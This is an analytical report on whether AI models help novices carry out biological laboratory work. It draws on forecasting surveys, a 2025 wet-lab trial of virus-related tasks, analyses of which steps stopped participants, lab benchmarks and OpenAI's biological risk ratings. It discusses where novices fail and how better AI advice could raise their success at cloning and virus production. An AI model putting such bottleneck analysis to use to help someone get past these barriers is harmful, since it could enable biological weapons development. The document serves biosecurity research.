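Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups' forecasts of the main result. The gap between the virologists and everyone else on the AI group's success rate came closest (p = 0.065). Comparing the superforecasters with all the experts gave p-values of 0.24 for the AI group and 0.73 for the internet group. The institute also used a bootstrap, redrawing respondents at random from the original sample many times to see how much the medians changed. In more than 75% of these redrawn samples, the superforecasters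 had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. This order is therefore likely, but there is a real chance that it only reflects who happened to answer.

Every group forecast too high, so the group with the lowest forecasts was necessarily the most accurate. A single trial can't show whether the superforecasters understood laboratory work better or were more cautious about big claims. Caution would be enough to explain the result, and DellaVigna and Vivalt found that expertise in a field did not make forecasts of its experiments more accurate.

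### How the result changed estimates of risk

In the same survey, Parry and colleagues asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The 15 respondents who forecast the trial's results best also disagreed widely. Their median was 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, about a seventyfold range.

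Three months later, the institute told respondents the result and asked again. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 most accurate respondents, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Respondents cut their estimates of how many novices could make a virus from start to finish by much more, so they evidently thought the risk of an outbreak also depends on other things.

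They also estimated the risk if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models and 5% of the internet group completed the tasks. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group also succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The last figure is close to the median of 1.25% in the institute's earlier survey, which was for a world in which AI let half of all non-experts make live influenza virus.

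On this scale, replacing the 27% the panel expected with the 5% the trial found should have cut the risk estimate by more than half, but the median fell by only a third. The comparison is rough because the scale refers to an imagined trial in 2026, while the actual result came from 2025. Respondents may reasonably have decided that a trial of 2025 models provides little evidence about 2028, but that reasoning would also weaken the case for using any trial to estimate risk a few years ahead.

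Respondents agreed more closely about the risk in the second survey. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial result and to the chance to see one another's forecasts. The trial result is evidence about the risk, but seeing other people's forecasts draws respondents toward the middle estimate even if it is wrong.

### Forecasts for a repeat

In the second survey, respondents also predicted the AI group's success rate if someone repeated the trial with newer models. The median prediction was 7% for 2026, with the middle half of answers between 6% and 7.5%. For 2030 the median was 11%, with the middle half between 8% and 15%.

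The panel had recently expected 27% for 2025. After one surprising result, it predicted less than half that figure for models five years newer. Its 7% forecast for 2026 is about what the internet group had already achieved without AI. The panel may have overcorrected, and Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expect.

Repeating the trial at the same size would be a weak test of the 2026 forecast. If the true success rate were 7%, a group of 77 would produce two to ten successes (3% to 13%) about 95% of the time. A result near the 27% that respondents first predicted would clearly refute the forecast, but a result of 12% would not.

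Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, but it does not appear to have published a repeat by early December 2026. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, still relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence about novices in the laboratory. If nobody runs the trial with models from 2026, the 7% forecast will never be scored.

### Was the trial too small?

Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group, which would give them a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected, a rise in success from 18.8% to 40.4%. Success turned out to be far rarer, and rarer events need larger samples. Using the internet group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of success (the chance of success divided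 by the chance of failure) are twice as high in one group as in the other.

The median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it, an odds ratio of about 2.7. The superforecasters' forecast corresponds to about 2.2. Even if the superforecasters had been exactly right about the relative effect of AI, a trial with this little statistical power would probably have failed to detect it. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site's trial had, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate.

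This criticism is correct, so the finding of "no significant difference" is poor evidence that AI made no difference. The trial is much better evidence against a large effect, which is the conclusion Active Site draws. It also measured how often novices succeed without AI. In a post for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors describes this baseline as a major point of disagreement before the trial. The forecasts support this, since the virologists predicted 30% and the superforecasters 8%.

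### Outdated models

The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. METR notes that AI companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. By the time of publication, the models most participants had relied on were no longer the best available. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalyzed the participants' conversations and found consequential errors that 2026 models no longer make. That is a reason to suspect that the panel's 7% figure for 2026 is too low.

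METR acknowledges in its post that companies can't run an eight-week trial for every model, because they have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. It proposes that they keep using benchmarks for each release while independent teams run a large trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks still predict anything useful. If a trial found serious uplift, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers. This would not work for a model that people can download, because the company can't take it back.

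Finding staff for such a trial is harder than finding money. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model adds little to it. The trial also took the full attention of four people for over a year.

### Novices who use AI badly

A trial like this understates what a model could do for more skilled users if its participants use the model poorly. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second week and the last, the AI group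 became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

Hong and colleagues found no reliable link between heavier AI use and success, whether they measured use by the amount of text or the number of images. They could test this only on the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the others. The result is also hard to interpret, since people who are struggling may ask for more help, which would hide any benefit from asking.

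There is good evidence that AI can help novices a lot with work done on a computer. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology questions and computer tasks as novices without it. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both trials, concludes that knowledge barriers are falling faster than physical ones. It also raises a case that neither trial covers, in which a novice plans an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of practical skill would then matter much less, so the laboratory trial's low success rates would be a poor guide to the outcome.

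The objection matters less if the question is what typical beginners could do with the models of mid-2025, because real beginners would be clumsy too. But attackers would have more than 156 hours to learn, and Active Site did not let its participants study the techniques at home. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

### Novices or experts

Some critics think the trial studied the wrong people. Someone with partial training can ask precise questions, recognize bad advice and carry out good advice, so a better model should help that person before it helps a beginner. If so, a policy that waits for uplift among novices will take effect only after AI has begun helping people who are closer to succeeding. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that users with university-level biology may gain more than novices. Hong and colleagues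 offer a similar explanation for the gap between their result and reports of AI speeding up the work of trained researchers.

The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. If only a tiny fraction of people would ever want to cause an epidemic, almost all of them would lack laboratory training, so a small increase in each one's chance of success could add more risk than a large increase for a few experts. Which effect is bigger depends on how much more likely a trained attacker is to succeed, which the trial did not measure.

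The trial also doesn't show whether experience affects how much people gain from AI. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from it on the cell-growing task, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant practice, so even the more experienced participants were beginners.

Trials with experts will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and differ greatly from one another. Success is also harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, according to METR's post. METR urges researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. Active Site has said its method could extend to groups such as PhD students.

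## Which steps stopped the novices

In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI did not help more novices complete the three core tasks. Many biologists already believed that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that a chatbot can't supply, which would explain the result. If they are right, better models will change little, and the forecasters who expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in 2026 were right to be cautious. But success rates could rise quickly as models improve if the novices were stopped by bad advice. Active Site recorded enough about each task to partly test the biologists' explanation.

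### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The usual view, as in Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, is that an enormous gap separates having instructions from being able to carry them out. Biologists close it by failing repeatedly under someone who has done the work for years, so learning biology is more like learning plumbing or surgery than like learning other sciences. In Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the best-known proponent of this view says analysts wrongly thought about biological weapons as they did about nuclear ones. Because anyone can buy the equipment for biology, they concluded that the weapons must be easy to make and paid too little attention to other barriers. She formed her view of the difficulty through an oral history of US and Soviet work on biological weapons.

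In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published at the end of 2025, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. Their main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian terrorist with no scientific training who taught himself difficult chemistry from the internet and built a bomb. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory work done with animal viruses, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of their report. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus.

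Both pieces of evidence are limited. One success shows that a self-taught person can do such work, but not how many others tried and failed. The conversations with the models tested the quality of the advice but didn't test what a novice could do with it.

Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people can't easily put into words, so anything a model manages to explain stops being tacit. On that definition, "AI can't pass on tacit knowledge" is true whatever AI can do, so we can't use it to predict the result of a trial. It is more useful to ask which skills novices lack and how long those skills take to learn.

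In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long people need to acquire them. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Learning to follow a whole procedure in order, or to recognize a common failure, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions, or to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented, can take years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and that critics make the barrier look higher by lumping all these skills together.

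They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems. These figures show that ordinary people can learn the skills, but most of those students had teachers. Active Site's novices did not, so their results are better evidence about someone working alone.

Revill and Jefferson, who study biological weapons policy, argue that information technology has eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, but only partly.

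### Results for each task

If hands-on skill were the barrier that AI can't remove, novices should have struggled most with tasks that depend on touch and a trained eye, and AI should have helped them with planning but little with bench work.

The trial team had made a similar guess. Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations to estimate a success rate for each core task, so that they could work out how many people to recruit. They expected 53% of the internet group and 58% of the AI group to succeed at growing cells, 58.5% and 85.5% at cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), and 42% and 63% at producing a virus. They thus expected AI to help most with cloning, which involves a lot of planning on a computer, and least with growing cells.

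The reverse happened. The AI group's clearest gain on any task was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. In cloning, the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group. Only 12 of its 77 members (15.6%) succeeded, less than a fifth of the expected rate.

Growing cells is a standard example of tacit skill, because it requires keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. More than half of the novices managed it without AI or a teacher. Hong and colleagues write that this was much better than anticipated and casts doubt on the assumption that the task is hard for beginners. Their own planning figure of 53% was almost exactly right, so they must have been comparing the result with what experts usually say.

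The evidence that AI helped novices grow cells is only suggestive. The p-value was 0.059, on a test that looked only for a benefit from AI. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider: 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, against 62.5% of the control group, with a p-value of 0.025. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks and did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so one result of this strength was more likely to arise by chance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts, which makes a real effect more believable.

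The participants' conversations with the models help explain the pattern. People could get clear step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For cloning, they needed a model to analyze DNA and recommend the right supplies, and the models often got this wrong. The AI group made its first request for cloning materials sooner than the internet group but was no better at requesting the correct ones.

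Participants' own ratings are a weaker guide to which steps stopped them. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants preferred YouTube to the AI models because watching a technique teaches it better than reading about it. The groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so the AI group's declining confidence in AI probably did not come from finding the work harder. But a novice who follows a wrong recommendation may never learn that it was wrong, and could easily blame their own technique for the failure.

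### How an early lead disappears

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The AI group was ahead at every step except the final step of cloning.

These are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, because the steps come in sequence. A group that gets more people through the first step of a task will usually have more people at the next one too. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model of how far each person got. It puts the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

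One group can do better than another at almost every step of a procedure and still complete it only slightly more often. Suppose a procedure has five steps, and AI raises the chance of passing each of the first four from 80% to 88% but doesn't help with the fifth, which only one person in ten can do.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing each of the first four steps | 80% | 88% |
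| Chance of reaching the fifth step | 41% | 60% |
| Chance of passing the fifth step | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of completing all five | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| Expected successes among 77 people | 3.2 | 4.6 |

AI raises the chance of end-to-end success by almost half, but in groups of 77 that means one or two extra people, which luck can easily hide or reverse. A trial would need more than 2,000 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A much smaller trial would detect the difference in how many people reach the fifth step, 60% against 41%.

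Gains at early steps can also disappear completely by the end. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people reach the last step without AI and 20 of them pass it. With AI, 50 people reach the last step, but the extra ten, who would otherwise have been stopped earlier, are weaker than the others and all fail, so 20 people finish in each group.

The trial's results fit either explanation. To tell them apart, researchers need to know why people failed at the step where the lead disappeared. For cloning, the original records turned out to be misleading.

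### What the laboratory notebooks showed

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on one planning step in the cloning task, where participants chose which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. They expected AI to be especially useful for this step because it required no laboratory skill.

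In the original records, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them were counted as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) then succeeded in the laboratory, which appeared to confirm that the hands-on work was the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks for what each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people, including the four who already counted as wrong, had used pieces that could not work. Another four had the right pieces but joined them incorrectly. Only 29 had used a workable plan.

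| Where the AI group stopped in the cloning task | People | Share of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 22% |
| Used pieces that could not work | 27 | 35% |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong way of joining them | 4 | 5% |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 | 22% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 16% |

Of the 29 people with a sound plan, 12 (41%) therefore succeeded at the hands-on work, about twice the rate the original records implied. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that some of the missing uplift may come from the models' mistakes rather than from a lack of hand skill that no model could fix.

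The paper presents 41% as the highest plausible hands-on success rate, because nobody can know whether the people with a wrong plan would have failed in the laboratory anyway. This caveat is serious, since people who work out a correct plan are probably more careful or more able, and so would probably do better at the bench too. If everyone with a wrong plan would have failed, the rate for the whole group of 60 would be 20%, and the true figure could be anywhere between 20% and 41%. The sample is also small, and 12 out of 29 is consistent with an underlying rate between about 26% and 59%.

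The counts also include only the last attempt, so someone who started with a sound plan, failed at the bench and then switched to a worse plan would count as a planning failure, although hands-on difficulty had stopped them first. They cover the AI group alone, so they don't show whether people without AI chose any better.

Even taken at face value, the new figures don't show that hand skill is unimportant. Planning errors stopped 31 people and the hands-on stage stopped 17, but the hands-on stage looks slightly harder when judged by the share of people reaching each stage who got through it, which was 41% for hands-on work and 48% for planning. Each stage stopped more than half of the people who reached it, so neither was the only major obstacle.

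Better advice on this one computer-based step could have roughly doubled the number of people who completed the cloning task. If all 60 had used a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed it instead of 12. Even so, two thirds of the AI group would have failed, and cloning was only one of the three core tasks.

Newer models probably give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make the main errors, and that the 2025 models had coped much worse with badly written questions, the kind novices tend to ask. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) describes a RAND test of a different design task. Every model tested that was released before GPT-5 made the same small mistake, which would have ruined the result in the laboratory. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all avoided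 it. Active Site's participants could use two of the models that made the mistake, o3 and Claude Opus 4, from the start. These results strengthen the suspicion that the 7% forecast for 2026 is too low, although novices still have to ask the right question and follow the answer.

### A ten-person trial at Los Alamos

The US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a much smaller trial that also tracked people step by step. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. They had to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein, which took three days.

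| First attempt | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day two | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day three | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Completed all three days | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Day two was the bottleneck for both groups, and the AI group gained most of its lead then. This is consistent with AI helping with practical work, but with five people in each group, a lead at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if AI made no difference. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are higher than they would be for people working alone.

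Participants could then try again. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three people in the internet group and four in the AI group had succeeded after two attempts. But their counts for the internet group add up to only two, one on each attempt.

The researchers' observations of participants are more informative than the totals. In early tests, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound, and it often told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Proponents of the tacit-knowledge view would expect a general model to miss this kind of local detail, which people learn by working in a particular laboratory. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem, although participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

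### How models handle routine laboratory evidence

The cloning errors happened when models had to work with the details of a particular experiment. Several benchmarks from the fall of 2026 test that ability. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw results such as images and instrument readings. GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7% and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese report on the new tests. In one task, GPT-6 Astra missed some bacterial colonies and counted empty spots as others, so its total was about 12% too high. A novice who relied on the model to judge whether an experiment had worked would get much better answers than a few months earlier, but some would still be wrong, and the novice might not be able to tell which.

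Choosing what to do next seems to be harder for models than reading results. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from the older LAB-Bench, gave five models the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. Those criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so a model could lose points for a sensible alternative. Reilly and colleagues also found that a one-sentence hint often showed that a model had the knowledge it needed. Unlike an experienced scientist, a novice usually can't supply such a hint.

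DeepTech also describes a test without novices. *AI Scientists' Last Exam* connected seven models to two automated chemistry laboratories, where the models chose the experiments and machines carried out 4,079 of them. In the hardest task, finding a mixture that met a target, none of the 54 runs succeeded. GPT-5.5 scored about 91 for optimizing mixtures in simulation and about 16 on real equipment.

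Clumsiness can't explain that gap. Part of the difficulty was noisy measurements and drifting equipment. In 20 runs the equipment began to dispense the wrong amounts without the model being told, and the model got back on target in 12 of them. One model noticed that an old mixture now gave a different result, but kept using the old data alongside the new until the last round. Recognizing that something has gone wrong and knowing which results to stop trusting are near the difficult end of Jia and colleagues' ranking. Much of what biologists call tacit knowledge may be this kind of judgment rather than dexterity, and models can improve at it.

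Trained scientists seem to meet the same limit, even though they already have the manual skills that novices lack. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Some of the difference may be because cells grow at their own speed.

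### What a trial needs to locate a bottleneck

Active Site's design could not fully separate the steps. Everyone received ready-made materials for producing a virus, so failing at cloning did not stop anyone from trying to produce one. But only people who had succeeded at growing cells could try. Participants also chose which tasks to work on, and some tasks became available later than others. Hong and colleagues accept that they can't cleanly separate the effect of AI on any one task from the effects of these choices.

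Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting a procedure into segments that everyone attempts, even if they failed the one before. They also recommend making the procedure hard enough that few people finish it without AI, to leave room for AI to help. They doubt that such studies can ever be large enough for conventional significance tests and would rather collect detailed observations of a few people. Observation did reveal the red-button problem. But people differ so much in ability that a study of a few can't show whether AI or luck produced a difference. Active Site needed its 153 participants to see even a modest effect on the task of growing cells.

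In the notebook study, requesting the right materials was a poor sign of having the right plan, so researchers should also record what people in both groups did at each step.

The best way to tell bad planning from poor hand skill would be to give a correct plan to a random half of each group. The plan would raise success rates a lot if planning is the bottleneck, but only a little if hand skill is. Among people with the plan, any remaining advantage for AI users would measure how much AI helps at the bench. Suppose a correct plan doubled the success rate in cloning from 16% to 32%. A trial with about 120 people given the plan and 120 without it would have a 90% chance of detecting that difference, and a team that has already run a trial with 153 people could manage one of that size.

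Measuring progress continuously would make better use of participants because it uses data from everyone, including those who would never finish. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to an older or a newer AI model for the same programming task. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with the older one reached in eight. Comparing models this way also measures what each new generation adds, which a comparison with the internet alone can't do once few people work without AI.

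Segmented trials that give everyone a fresh start at each step measure how hard each step is, but not how often one person would get through all of them, because they leave out errors carried over from one step to the next. Multiplying the separate pass rates would give the wrong answer if the people who pass one step are also better at the next. Researchers would still need some participants to work straight through from beginning to end.

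## Forecasts that OpenAI would raise its biological risk rating, and the written-task trials

Companies seldom have laboratory trial results when they release a model, so they rate its biological risk mainly from written tests and expert opinion. OpenAI publishes its ratings. At the end of 2024, a few hundred people predicted whether OpenAI's biological risk rating would go up within a year.

### The survey

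AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments to the public, ran the survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) count 421 respondents after filtering the data. They publicized the survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks. Respondents could skip any question.

Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with the organizers, found that 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The respondents were thus inclined to expect dangerous AI. The organizers did not ask about their experience with biology.

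One question was whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a system with a "High" pre-safeguard score for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The score at the time was "Medium", and the median respondent put the chance of a rise to "High" at 30%. The nine people who answered *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) on the forecasting site Metaculus put it at 40%.

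OpenAI raised the rating in July 2025, which gives the 30% forecast a Brier score of 0.49, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. The same respondents had been close on most of the survey's questions about AI benchmarks, so their error seemed specific to biology.

### What "high" meant

When respondents answered, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined the risk ratings. A model was rated medium if it helped experts create a known threat. It was rated high if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave enough help that anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, could create a threat. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

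OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* on April 15, 2025, three months after the survey closed. Under the new version, a model is rated high if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI counts anyone with basic technical training in a relevant field as a novice. Help with new threats had been one of the two ways to reach high, but it now counts only at the top level, "critical", and only if the threats are highly dangerous. OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a separate research list.

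The new definition doesn't specify what share of novices a model must enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, points out that it could be 0.01% or 100%. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 6.6% of novices completed the core tasks without AI. If a model raised that to 10%, one reader could conclude that it enables novices and another that it doesn't, because nine in ten would still fail. In such cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, uses "holistic judgment" to make a recommendation, which senior management can accept or reject.

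In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues announced that the survey's CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI no longer tracked the same category after the revision. The published results nevertheless count it as a yes.

### A precautionary rating

OpenAI had signaled the change early in 2025, when it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In April it rated o3 and o4-mini below the high threshold. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on June 18, predicted that coming models would cross that threshold. It also conceded that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

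The decision came on July 17 with the release of ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company does "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". OpenAI used almost the same words when it gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Boaz Barak, who was not sure the agent would enable a novice to cause such harm but thought releasing it without full safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the threat of weapons of mass destruction, praised the company in its *Risky Business* for acting before it had proof.

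OpenAI reasoned that although each new model was only slightly better than the last, earlier models had already been close to the threshold for a higher risk rating, so a series of small improvements could cross it without any one of them standing out.

The evidence was mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting questions. It did better than all of them on questions about flawed laboratory procedures, but worse than the median scientist, who scored 42%. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that require searching the literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. It also failed on 15 virology questions that o3 usually got wrong.

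Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields, because these groups already have laboratory experience and judgment. They said less experienced users would still need practical skills, and some of the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI reported no trial in which novices used the agent.

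### Was 30% a mistake about uplift?

Epoch AI thinks forecasters missed the rise in OpenAI's biological risk rating mostly because they underestimated how much models would help non-experts. Some respondents may have expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a higher risk, but that would also have lowered their forecasts for the other risk categories, and the median forecaster correctly expected rises in cybersecurity and model autonomy. Many respondents argued that AI would struggle to produce truly new threats, and Epoch agrees. Epoch judges that GPT-5.2, released late in 2025, seems to have met the 2023 definition.

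That conclusion is stronger than anything OpenAI claimed in 2025 for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5. A company decides its own rating, so forecasting one requires guessing how cautious the company will be as well as what its models can do. Suppose one respondent thought there was a 30% chance that models would enable novices, and that OpenAI would raise the rating only if they did. Another thought the chance was 10%, but that even if models didn't enable novices, there was a 22% chance OpenAI would raise the rating as a precaution. Both would forecast a 30% chance of a higher rating (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.22 ≈ 0.30), and we couldn't tell from OpenAI's decision which of them understood uplift better.

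By July, a high rating also meant less additional work for the company than respondents might have assumed, because it had already put early versions of the required safeguards on o3, a model it rated below high.

Epoch supports its reading by citing a study in which, it says, superforecasters and biology experts "drastically" underestimated uplift. This is presumably the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, but that panel's clear error was in predicting when a model would match virologists on a written test. When the institute later asked a panel to forecast uplift itself, for the laboratory trial, every group of forecasters overestimated it. The trial's results came out only weeks after Epoch's analysis.

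The trial doesn't prove OpenAI wrong either. Its internet group had no AI tools, which made it close to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's definition. But for most of the trial the leading OpenAI model available was o3, which the company had rated below high. Finding little uplift from o3 is consistent with that rating, though it makes a sudden jump to dangerous uplift in the next model less plausible, especially as OpenAI described the improvement as incremental.

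Anthropic had more direct evidence when it made a similar decision two months earlier. Zhang and colleagues note that novices in Anthropic's own trials were notably better at planning how to acquire biological weapons when they used AI, and that this result contributed to Anthropic applying a stricter safety level to Claude Opus 4. Participants in the laboratory trial could also use Claude Opus 4, but it did not help them complete the core tasks.

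### From no effect to a large one on written tasks

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* summarizes two well-known trials of uplift that respondents could have consulted in December 2024. RAND had people plan a biological attack with or without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, on questions about creating a biological threat. GPT-4 gave them at most a mild advantage over the internet alone, and it was not statistically significant.

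Both trials probably understated what the models of the time could do, though for different reasons. RAND's participants used public versions and often ran into refusals. OpenAI's participants had a research version with fewer restrictions, and accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for experts and 0.25 for students. But with 50 experts and 50 students, each split between two groups, gains of this size are hard to tell from chance. Forecasters who thought real uplift for novices was unlikely were following the published evidence, which concerned models at least a generation older than those of 2025.

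By 2026 the results on written tasks looked very different. Zhang and colleagues tested two groups of novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the shorter questions over two months, alternating from task to task between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people, with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, did the coding and long planning tasks, usually one each.

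Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval as one for an odds ratio, and 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio too, because their adjusted accuracies were about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.4. Either way the effect is large, but novices with AI still answered incorrectly more than four times out of five.

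Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On the VCT they averaged 27.7%, against 22.2% for virologists and 5.1% for novices without AI. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens they averaged 41.3%, against 31.0% for experts and 10.4% for novices without AI. Experts did better on a test of molecular biology methods, averaging 32.5% against 25.3%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so these comparisons don't show what experts could do with the same models.

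The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. A few participants had found questions from that exam posted online, so this result is weak evidence that the novices improved on the models' answers. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that many lost points by overruling correct answers.

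The trial covers many questions, but the same ten participants wrote most of the answers. Some participants had evaluated language models before, so they may have used them more skillfully than typical novices. These limits cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction.

### Better plans that still fail

Scoring questions one by one makes novices look more capable than judging their whole plans does. In RAND's 2024 study, expert graders found flaws in the plans that made success extremely unlikely, whether or not the planners had used AI. In a small 2025 Anthropic trial, AI somewhat improved novices' plans, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

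Trained biologists also did better on written tasks when they had AI models. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, people with doctorates did about twice as well on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 biologists, those with Claude Mythos Preview earned an average of 64% of the available credit, compared with 37% for those without it, a statistically significant difference. Graders did not consider any of the plans fully workable.

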